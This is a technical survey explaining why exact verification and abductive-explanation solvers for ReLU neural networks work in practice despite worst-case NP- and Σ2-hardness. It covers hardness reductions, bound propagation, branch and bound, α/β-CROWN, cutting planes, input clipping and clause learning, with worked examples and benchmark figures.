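# Why exact verification and explanation solvers work on trained neural networks despite worst-case hardness

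## What exact solvers decide about a network, and why their success needs explaining

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given range, or finding an input on which it does not. A related task, formal explanation, means finding a set of input features that guarantees the network's decision. Both tasks are computationally hard in the worst case. Programs that solve them exactly still finish on many trained networks, some with millions of parameters, but specialists differ considerably on how far this success extends.

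### Networks and verification queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum z. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. Much of the verification literature deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU neuron passes a positive sum on unchanged (the neuron is on) and replaces a negative sum with 0 (the neuron is off).

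Apart from its ReLUs, such a network is linear. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. Among all inputs that share a pattern, the output is a linear function of the input, and computers can quickly answer questions about linear functions under linear constraints. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can be as many as 2^n for n ReLUs.

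For example, a toy network has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum, the absolute value of x. If x must lie between 1 and 2, one neuron is always on and the other always off. If x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, each neuron can be on or off. Verifiers distinguish these situations by bound propagation. They start from the limits on the input and compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on every neuron, layer by layer. A neuron is unstable if its limits allow both states, and stable otherwise. Only unstable neurons can switch between on and off within a region, so a region with k of them contains at most 2^k on/off patterns. The actual number can be smaller. Over the range from −1 to 1, the toy network has two unstable neurons and therefore four conceivable patterns, but no input turns both neurons on.

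A verification query consists of an input region and an output condition. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, write it as the implication that if the input x lies in the region C, then the output f(x) satisfies the property P. The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier, which Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, illustrate with an image of a handwritten 7. The network scores each of the ten digits and answers with the highest-scoring one. The region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a perturbation radius ε, and the condition is that the score for 7 stays above the other nine. The property holds if every image in the region meets this condition, and any image in the region that doesn't is a counterexample.

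We can summarize such a query by the minimum, over all images in the region, of the score for 7 minus the highest competing score. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as this minimum being greater than zero. A positive minimum is the query's margin, the distance between the network's worst output and the value at which the property would fail.

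Queries can also concern properties other than robustness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible advisories. In one query, they checked whether a network could ever advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was directly ahead. The region for this query is a whole class of encounters, not centred on any particular input.

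Testing can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. A 28 by 28 digit image has 784 pixels, so the region around it is a box with 2^784 corners, and even testing every corner could miss a counterexample elsewhere in the box. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines correctly whether the property holds. An incomplete verifier needs less computation because it works with an approximation of the network, but it sometimes cannot reach a verdict.

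A complete verifier can fail to answer in practice because its time is limited. For the field's annual contest, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The word "exact" describes only the algorithm, and the program that runs it usually rounds its numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and left a full guarantee of correctness under rounding as a future goal. Nine years later, Troxell and colleagues still found problems with numerical tolerances, and one implementation bug, in popular verifiers.

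### Explanations as verification queries

An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, when held at their values, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a stated region. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) brought the idea to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, with no limit on how far the other features could move. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) added a distance limit in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*.

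The limit changes the explanation considerably, as their example shows. A classifier takes three numbers and returns class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and class 0 otherwise. It assigns the input (1, 1, 1) to class 1. If free features may take any value, the only explanation is all three features together, because a large x2, a large x3 or x1 = 0 would each change the class. If the three features may change by at most 1 in total, fixing x1 at 1 is enough, because x2 + x3 can reach at most 3 and the class changes only when the sum exceeds 4.

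Checking whether a candidate set of features is an explanation is a verification query. The query fixes the features in the set at their given values within the original region and keeps the same output condition. A complete verifier then checks whether the property holds on this smaller region. If it does, the set is an explanation. If not, the verifier finds a counterexample that matches the original input on every feature in the set but receives a different class.

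Short explanations are more useful than long ones. An explanation is minimal if no single feature can be dropped from it, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, fixing the features x2 and x3 guarantees the class but fixing either of them alone does not, so the pair is minimal. It is not minimum, because fixing x1 alone also guarantees the class.

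Finding a minimum explanation can take far more computation than finding a minimal one. To find a minimal explanation, a solver starts with every feature fixed. It then frees the features one at a time, querying the verifier after each and fixing the feature again if there is a counterexample. One pass is enough, because fixing more features can never destroy a guarantee, so a 784-pixel image takes 784 queries. One pass is not enough to find a minimum explanation, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that the number of queries can grow exponentially in the worst case. The difficulty of finding a minimal explanation is therefore the difficulty of verification multiplied by the number of features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) draws the same conclusion for explanations within a limited distance. If verifiers are fast on the networks people train, minimal explanations are also feasible to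 compute, for the same reason.

### What worst-case hardness means

*Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) defines worst-case analysis as summarising an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its worst-case time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial time). If an algorithm takes exponential time, each added unit of size multiplies the work. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million and 2^n is about 2 × 10^90.

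NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check efficiently. Deciding whether a query has a counterexample is such a problem for ReLU networks, since a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Katz and colleagues gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends the hardness to networks with a single layer.

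Roughgarden points out that if P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem either gives wrong answers or takes longer than polynomial time on some inputs. A complete verifier never gives a wrong answer, so it must then take longer than polynomial time on some inputs.

The hardness result concerns how an algorithm behaves over an endless supply of instances of growing size, and it sets no lower limit on the time for one given network and query. The slow instances may also differ from one algorithm to another. Roughgarden likens the model of the data implicit in worst-case analysis to Murphy's law, with an adversary picking the instance after seeing the algorithm. NP-hardness by itself also does not imply a running time of 2^n, which is the figure for a program that goes through the activation patterns one by one.

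Such a program would be hopeless even on the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. At a billion patterns a second, 2^300 patterns would take about 2 × 10^81 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Katz and colleagues report that solvers that split every ReLU into its on and off cases showed exponential behaviour in practice and worked only on very small networks. Their program, Reluplex, proved one of the properties about an intruder directly ahead on all 42 networks to which the property applied. It made 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network, and took just under eight hours for all 42.

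A different property of the same family of networks concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks, using about 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. All 45 networks have the same number of ReLUs, so the ReLU count cannot explain why some cases were quick and others failed.

### Three questions inside the puzzle

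None of this contradicts the hardness theorem. A solver can finish on every instance anyone has ever posed and still take exponential time on others. The open question is why the instances people pose are so often not the slow ones. The same gap between theory and practice appears in other fields. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which routinely solves problems with millions of variables although it takes exponential time on contrived examples. Katz and colleagues, whose program extends the simplex method, compared their own results with those of SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula can be made true and often do so quickly despite NP-hardness. The comparison makes the success of verifiers less surprising but doesn't explain it.

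Claims that solvers perform "far beyond worst-case predictions" also run together three questions that call for different evidence.

The size of a network is a poor measure of what a solver has achieved on it, so differing claims about scale can all be true. Troxell and colleagues write that modern verifiers handle networks with millions of parameters. Boumazouza and colleagues, in the same year, write that exact methods "quickly become intractable for realistic networks". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) places the difficulty above a few million neurons. Troxell and colleagues show how a large network can be easy to verify by building instances in which the first layers map the whole input region to a single point. In one dimension, the function t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β) equals t for every x between α and β. The layers that follow receive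 a constant and return a constant, so the network can grow without limit while the query stays trivial in principle. The difficulty also depends on the perturbation radius. At radius 0 the region is one image, and a single run of the network settles the query. As the radius grows, neurons become unstable. A count of solved instances therefore means little without the regions, the time limits and the number of instances left unsolved.

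Solvers' high success rates may reflect how the test problems were chosen. In the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, whoever proposed a set of instances also set the time limits, under a cap of six hours for the whole set. The teams that entered tools then voted on which sets would count in the main track. There are good reasons to choose problems that some tools can solve, since a set on which every tool fails cannot rank the tools. The mix of answers also matters, because a verifier can score well on a set full of easy violations without proving anything difficult. Troxell and colleagues point out that a quick search for counterexamples often exposes violated properties, and that the more informative cases are those in which the property holds and the verifier has to prove it.

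A measurable property of the instances, such as a small number of unstable neurons or a large margin, might explain the success that remains. To count as an explanation, the property has to be measurable without running the solver to the end, since otherwise calling an instance easy would only mean that it was solved. The property should also identify the failures as well as the successes, and solving time should change when an experimenter alters it and keeps the rest of the instance the same. Existing benchmarks are a weak basis for such tests because, according to Troxell and colleagues, they record little about an instance's difficulty except how long verifiers took. If benchmark proposers keep the instances that finish within the time limit, they may also be filtering on the property under study, and a correlation measured on those instances can be weaker or stronger than it is among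 the queries that users of a network would want answered.

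## What the worst-case theorems say

Hardness proofs for verification use a reduction, which efficiently converts each instance of a known NP-hard problem into a network and a property, so that verifying the property answers the original instance. An efficient verifier would therefore give an efficient way to solve the NP-hard problem. The reduction sets every weight directly, without training, so how far the theorems apply to trained networks depends on how closely the constructed networks resemble them.

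### From Boolean formulas to networks

Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, as in "A or B or not C". Their network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with parts q1, q2 and q3, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 0 if all three parts are 0 and 1 otherwise. The max is a ReLU, which keeps a clause with three true parts from counting more than a clause with one. The network's output is the sum of these values, which equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. The query is whether any input produces that output.

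This works as long as each input is 0 or 1, but the input region is a box that also contains everything in between. If every variable is 1/2, the parts of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause counts as satisfied whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues therefore added two ReLUs for each input x to compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. At x = 1/2, for example, the result is 0. Katz and colleagues repaired the reduction in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange gave a different repair, which also takes two ReLUs and requires |x − 1/2| − 1/2 to be 0. This is true only at x = 0 and x = 1.

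The proof that the problem lies in NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as evidence for a "yes" answer, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they didn't limit how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. For a fixed pattern, linear programming either finds a counterexample with that pattern or shows that there is none, and known results about linear programs limit the number of digits needed. The argument also shows that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, a verifier can try every pattern in polynomial time. The same holds for queries with a bounded number of unstable neurons. For example, a query with ten unstable neurons requires at most 1,024 linear programs.

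One hidden layer is enough for hardness. Sälzer and Lange first showed this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* by compressing the construction into a single layer. For n variables, each represented by an input x between 0 and 1, the output is the sum of |x − 1/2| over the inputs, minus the sum of max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) over the clauses, where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's literals. Each input adds at most 1/2, and only when it is 0 or 1. Each clause that the assignment fails to satisfy subtracts 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. With m clauses, the network has 2n + m ReLUs, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600.

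Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a property is violated. Whether the property holds is a coNP question, which means that a "no" answer comes with evidence a computer can check efficiently. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then some properties that hold have no proof of polynomial length in any format that a computer could check efficiently. A better search strategy would not let a verifier prove those properties in polynomial time, because the record of its run would itself be such a proof.

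### A reduction in full: the largest cut of a graph

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a short reduction. A graph consists of nodes and edges, each of which joins two nodes. If we divide the nodes into two groups, the edges between the groups form a cut. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of at least k edges is NP-hard.

The network has one input xi between 0 and 1 for each node i of the graph, and its output is the sum of |xi − xj| over all edges (i, j). Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |xi − xj| = max(0, xi − xj) + max(0, xj − xi). When every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the nodes into two groups. An edge inside a group adds 0 to the output and an edge between the groups adds 1, so the output is the size of the cut.

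Values between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger output. If all inputs but one are fixed, the output is a constant plus a sum of V-shaped terms |x − a|, where x is the remaining input. Such a sum is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so its largest value on the interval from 0 to 1 occurs at one of the ends. Moving x to that end never lowers the output, and repeating this for each input in turn brings them all to 0 or 1. The largest output over the whole box is therefore the size of the largest cut, and the property "the output never exceeds k − 1" holds exactly when the graph has no cut of k or more edges.

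A triangle has three edges, so its network has six ReLUs. Each difference xi − xj can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which makes all six unstable. At the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the output is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4. Moving the first input to 0 raises the output to 1.8, and then moving the second to 1 raises it to 2. After that, the third input makes no difference. The maximum is 2 because two of the three nodes must be in the same group, and the edge between them adds nothing.

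Simple bound propagation gives an upper limit of 6 on the output, because each of the six ReLUs lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that also accounts for the two ReLUs of an edge never being on together lowers the limit to 3. Lowering it further to the true maximum of 2 requires showing that no input can push all three pairs fully apart, and on a large graph this is the largest-cut problem.

The number of activation patterns is a poor guide to this difficulty. Ignoring ties, the triangle network has only 6 of the 64 possible patterns, one for each order of the three inputs. If 20 nodes are all joined to each other, the network has 380 ReLUs and 20! patterns (about 2.4 × 10^18), but there are only 2^19 ways (about half a million) to divide the nodes into two groups. The difficulty also depends on the property, since finding the largest output is hard but finding the smallest is trivial because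 it is 0 whenever all inputs are equal.

Soltanalian relates this network to an earlier one in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* by Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024). Froese et al. give each edge a positive or negative integer weight and ask whether any cut has a positive total weight. Their network multiplies each |xi − xj| by the weight of its edge. With negative weights the output is no longer convex, so they use a different argument. The network is linear over all inputs whose coordinates are in the same order, and each of those inputs is a combination of inputs that represent cuts. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive at an input that represents a cut.

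Their version also removes the dependence on the box. The network has no constants, so halving every input halves the output. Therefore, if any input gives a positive output, so do inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues add suitable constants to move the origin to any chosen point z. They conclude that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that contains a small ball around some point. Shrinking the perturbation radius does not make the problem easy in the worst case.

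The construction works because every neuron switches between on and off exactly at z, so every neuron is unstable at every radius above 0. The output at z also equals the maximum that the property allows, so the margin is 0 even when the property holds. By contrast, an image that a trained network classifies with some confidence has a margin above 0. If no neuron switches exactly at the image, then all neurons are stable at some small enough radius and the query is linear, though that radius may be much smaller than the one a user cares about.

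*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness even for deep networks with a single input and four neurons per layer. Soltanalian's main theorem shows that small random noise in all the weights does not remove the hardness.

### Explanations

An explanation query adds a choice of features to the verification problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses such queries for classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. It calls an explanation a sufficient reason, and the features outside it may take either value.

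Checking whether a proposed set of input features is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. Barceló and colleagues compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x) and the "and" of n inputs as max(0, x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)), and they combine these to turn any Boolean formula into a network. If a formula is false for one assignment, the empty set explains that output only if the formula is false for every assignment. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also be a fast way to test whether formulas are satisfiable.

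Finding a minimal explanation takes only one such check per feature, but finding a minimum explanation is believed to be harder. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists is complete for the class Σ2 (sigma-two), which contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could also get the answer to any NP question in a single step. A property is violated if there exists an input with a certain output, whereas a short explanation exists if there is a set of at most k features such that fixing them keeps the prediction the same for all values of the others. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that complexity theorists believe Σ2 is strictly larger than both NP and coNP.

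The extra level means that even a correct explanation is hard for a solver to confirm, because each proposed explanation requires a complete verification query. There are also many candidates, since a 784-pixel image has about 2 × 10^22 sets of ten pixels. A solver doesn't have to try them all, because each counterexample rules out every set that contains none of the pixels where it differs from the image. Still, under standard assumptions, no method can find a minimum explanation in every case using only polynomially many verifier calls and efficient computation between them.

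Barceló and colleagues' results for simpler models help to locate the source of the difficulty. They proved the following:

| Model | Can changing at most k features flip the prediction? | Is this set an explanation? | Is there an explanation with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
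| ReLU network | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete |

In a linear classifier, a solver can rank the features by how much each supports the prediction and test whether the top k guarantee it. Decision trees have no such ranking, because the importance of one feature depends on which others are fixed. Checking whether a set of features guarantees a tree's prediction is easy, but finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. A fast verifier would therefore not by itself explain why solvers can find minimum explanations.

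### What the theorems predict for solvers

Even if P ≠ NP, the worst-case running time of an NP-hard problem could lie between polynomial and exponential. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in time whose exponent grows sublinearly in n, such as 2^√n. Froese and colleagues apply this hypothesis to the related problem of deciding whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

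If the hypothesis holds, Sälzer and Lange's one-layer reduction gives an exponential lower bound for verification. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so a verifier that always finished in about 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis. The bound is also exponential in the number of ReLUs, because the hypothesis implies the same limit for formulas whose number of clauses is only proportional to n, and these become networks whose number of ReLUs is proportional to n. No verifier can therefore guarantee a better running time than trying all the activation patterns, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

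That constant factor can make a large difference in practice. The hypothesis does not exclude a verifier that needs 2^(n/100) steps for n ReLUs, which is 8 steps for the 300 ReLUs of an aircraft network and about 10^3010 for a million. The theorems also don't show how common the hardest instances are, and an easy formula reduces to a query that some solver can answer easily.

None of these results shows that training produces hard instances. Soltanalian says his own theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on networks trained from a particular data distribution. Sälzer and Lange claim more practical relevance for their result. To answer the objection that their networks use a peculiar mix of weights (−1, 0, 1/2 and 1), they prove that verification stays NP-hard when every weight and constant comes from a set of three values: zero, any chosen positive number and any chosen negative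 one. They conclude that practical applications easily meet the requirements for hardness.

This answers the objection about the values of the weights but not the one about their arrangement. In the three-value networks, the formula still determines which neurons connect, through eight layers of purpose-built parts. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that every network with ordinary-looking weights is easy to verify.

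The constructed networks also differ from trained ones in ways that could affect a solver. In the largest-cut network, each ReLU takes only two inputs, with weights 1 and −1, and all the neurons are unstable over the whole box. In the one-layer formula network, the property fails only if the output reaches the construction's maximum, and a single unsatisfied clause keeps the output below it. Katz and colleagues' aircraft networks have five inputs and fully connected layers with trained weights. A five-input network built by the one-layer recipe could encode only a five-variable formula, which can be solved by trying 32 assignments. Networks with few inputs can still be hard, as Bournez and colleagues' single-input networks show, but those networks are hard because they pack a whole assignment into the digits of one number. Whether training ever produces an equally hard arrangement depends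 on the particular network and data. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and call for work on the parameters that determine how hard a class of models is in practice.

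## How complete verifiers avoid checking every activation pattern

A complete verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every activation pattern, but it can check many patterns with one calculation. If a bound on the output holds for a whole set of patterns and guarantees the property, the verifier can discard the set. Most current verifiers do this by branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) described the method for ReLU networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and showed that earlier programs, including Reluplex, were special cases of it.

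The verifier first computes guaranteed limits on every neuron and on the output. If the output limit proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the query into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and recomputes the limits in each. It discards every case whose limits prove the property and keeps splitting the others until no case remains or it finds a counterexample.

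### A network with four hidden neurons

A small network shows how the steps fit together. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which each lie between −1 and 1, and four hidden neurons with these weighted inputs:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- z3 = x1 + x2 + 3
- z4 = 0.5·x1 − 2

Each neuron returns h = max(0, z), and the output is y = h1 + h2 − h3 + h4. The property to verify is that y is always below −0.5.

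Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so the first two neurons are unstable. The third is always on, because z3 lies between 1 and 5, and the fourth is always off, because z4 lies between −2.5 and −1.5. We can therefore replace h3 by z3 and h4 by 0 everywhere in the region, which leaves 4 of the 16 on/off patterns.

The crudest upper bound on the output adds the extreme values of its terms. Since h1 and h2 are at most 2 and h3 is at least 1, y is at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. This bound is far too high because no input produces all three extremes together. For example, h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h3 is 5. Verifiers track such dependencies by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number.

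A stable neuron is already linear. For an unstable neuron with limits l below 0 and u above 0, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The last of these is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and at u. Together they enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent graph. With l = −2 and u = 2, they give h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, and therefore

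y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) − z3 = −x2 − 1.

The right-hand side is largest at x2 = −1, where it equals 0. This upper bound is much better than 3 but still doesn't prove that y is below −0.5, so the verifier has to split.

| Case | Linear upper limit on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −x2 − 1 | 0 | split z1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 − 2 | −1 | discard |
| z1 ≤ 0 | −x1/2 − 3·x2/2 − 2 | 0 | split z2 |
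| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | −2·x2 − 3 | −1 | discard |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | −x1 − x2 − 3 | −1 | discard |

The verifier proves the property by discarding three cases. The first covers two activation patterns because the verifier never had to decide whether z2 was on or off. In larger problems, one discarded case can cover many more patterns. If a query has k unstable neurons, a case discarded after s splits covers up to 2^(k − s) patterns.

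Verifiers also look for counterexamples during the search. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) run the network on an input where the linear limit is worst. In the example, these are the inputs with x2 = −1, and the network returns −1 on all of them. They satisfy the property, but they would be counterexamples if it required y to be below −1.5.

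### Computing the limits quickly

Ferrari and colleagues describe how a verifier obtains the linear limit in a deeper network by working backwards from the output. The verifier starts with the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. For an upper limit, it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper lines and neurons that have negative coefficients with their lower lines. This gives an expression in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. If the result is a·x + c and each input xj can move by up to εj from a central value, the largest value of this expression is a·x at the centre, plus the sum of |aj|·εj, plus c.

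Bunel and colleagues instead bounded the cases by solving linear programs, and found that solving them could become a bottleneck as networks grew. Working backwards mainly requires matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. However, it gives a looser bound, because it uses only one line below each neuron, whereas the triangle has two lower edges.

α-CROWN recovers some of the lost precision by choosing the lower line well. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above max(0, z), so a verifier is free to pick the slope that gives the best limit. The example network shows the effect if we ask for its smallest output instead of its largest. Using h1 ≥ α1·z1 and h2 ≥ α2·z2, we get

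y ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2 − 1)·x2 − 3.

If both slopes are 0, this guarantees only that y is at least −5. If α1 is 1 and α2 is 0, both inputs drop out and the lower limit is −3, the true minimum. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes to them that raise the lower limit.

β-CROWN makes use of the splits. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the output is h2 − x1 − x2 − 3, and since h2 is at least 0, y is at least −x1 − x2 − 3. Over the whole square this falls to −5 at the corner (1, 1). That corner doesn't belong to the case, because z1 is 2 there. β-CROWN adds β·z1 to the limit, with β at least 0. Within the case z1 is never positive, so the sum is still a valid lower limit, and with β = 1 it rises to −3. This correction matters for completeness. Even after a verifier has split every unstable neuron, a limit computed over the whole box can fail because of a point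 outside the case.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines both methods with branch and bound. It can split on neurons, as in the example, or cut the input box in two. According to Ferrari and colleagues, cutting the box is inefficient when there are many inputs, since halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds barely changes the limits. Cutting the box suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five.

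The choice of which neuron to split also affects how many cases the verifier must check. A widely used score takes the greatest height of the triangle, −l·u/(u − l), and weights it by the neuron's estimated effect on the network's output. This height is the most that the relaxation can overstate the neuron's own output. In the example, both unstable neurons have a height of 1, and splitting them in the opposite order also takes three cases.

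### Why verifiers still have to split

Better slopes cannot remove the need to split the problem in this example. The limits of −2 and 2 on z1 and z2 are exact, and the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between them. Yet the upper limit on the output is 0, although the true maximum is −1. In 2019 Salman and colleagues called this kind of obstacle a convex relaxation barrier. Ferrari and colleagues summarise that result as a fundamental limit on the precision of every convex relaxation that considers ReLU neurons individually.

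The error arises because the triangles allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce. At the input (0, −1), the true values of h1 and h2 are 0 and 1, but the triangles allow 0.5 and 1.5. Each value is possible given only its own neuron's limits, but their sum exceeds the true sum by 1, which is the error in the limit on y.

An inequality that involves both neurons can remove this error. The sum h1 + h2 is a convex function of the inputs and equals x1 + 1 at the four corners of the square, so it is at most x1 + 1 throughout the square. The two triangles give only the weaker bound x1 + 2. With the joint inequality, y is at most −x2 − 2, which is never above −1, so the verifier proves the property without splitting.

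Such inequalities are called cutting planes because they cut impossible combinations out of the relaxation. Ferrari and colleagues add inequalities on groups of neurons within branch and bound and report that this raised the share of images they could certify by up to 28% on difficult networks. α,β-CROWN includes GCP-CROWN, a general method for using cutting planes. A complete set of joint inequalities for the whole network would make splitting unnecessary, but finding it is as hard as the original query, so verifiers add some cutting planes and split neurons to handle the rest. Each split replaces one triangle with two exact lines, and once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear problem.

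### Clipping the input region

A split can also narrow the limits on other neurons, but recomputing those limits is slow. On large networks, α,β-CROWN used to calculate them once at the start and reuse them in every case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeating the full calculation can take 10 seconds per case on a network with three hidden layers. Its method instead shrinks the input box and re-evaluates the linear expressions the verifier has already stored, which takes 0.3 seconds.

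In the example, the first linear limit, −x2 − 1, proves the property wherever x2 is above −0.5, so a counterexample would need x2 between −1 and −0.5. In this smaller box, z1 ranges from −2 to 0.5 and z2 from −0.5 to 2, which makes the triangles narrower. The new limit on the output is −1.6·x2 − 2.2, which is at most −0.6, so the verifier proves the property without splitting a neuron.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It keeps the region a box, so it can retain some points that the constraint excludes. Complete clipping instead calculates the best limit on a chosen neuron under the constraint itself. With one constraint, this reduces to maximising a piecewise-linear function of a single multiplier, like the β above. The maximum lies at zero or at a point where two pieces meet, and the program finds it by sorting these points.

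In another small network from their paper, splitting on one neuron can determine the state of another. The weighted inputs are z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7, with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. Before the split, z2 ranges from −13 to 5. If z1 is off, x1 can be at most 1 and x2 must be at least 5/7. In this smaller box z2 is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is off as well. Complete clipping tightens this bound to the exact maximum, −3.

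Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the inputs: the aircraft networks, nn4sys and lsnc. The lsnc benchmark concerns neural controllers for moving systems. Its properties involve a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall as the system moves, and this fall proves that the system settles down. The table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping and with complete clipping. Each time is the total over the instances verified by that version.

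| Benchmark | Instances verified | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 40 in both | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft networks | 138, then 139 | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 194 in both | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because the verifier processed about 63,000 cases a second with clipping, compared with about 1.2 million without it. On nn4sys, the extra work per case took more time than clipping saved. Relaxed clipping, which needs less computation, took 1,166 seconds on nn4sys when combined with a change in the order of the steps.

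### Learning from discarded cases

A discarded case can also save work elsewhere in the search. If no counterexample exists with certain neurons on and others off, the verifier can record this combination as a conflict and reject any later case that contains it. SAT solvers use the same idea, called clause learning.

NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, builds its search around clause learning. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers describe it as a SAT-style search combined with a component that reasons about the network. The search treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and assigns values to these variables. The network component then computes bounds to check whether a counterexample could have those states. If none could, NeuralSAT records a clause that excludes the combination. The developers add that, unlike many other verifiers,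 it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

Short conflicts exclude more patterns than long ones. In the last case of the worked example, z1 and z2 were both off. But the limit on the output is already −1 when z2 is off and z1 is left unstable, so z1's state is irrelevant and the verifier can record the shorter conflict that z2 cannot be off in any counterexample.

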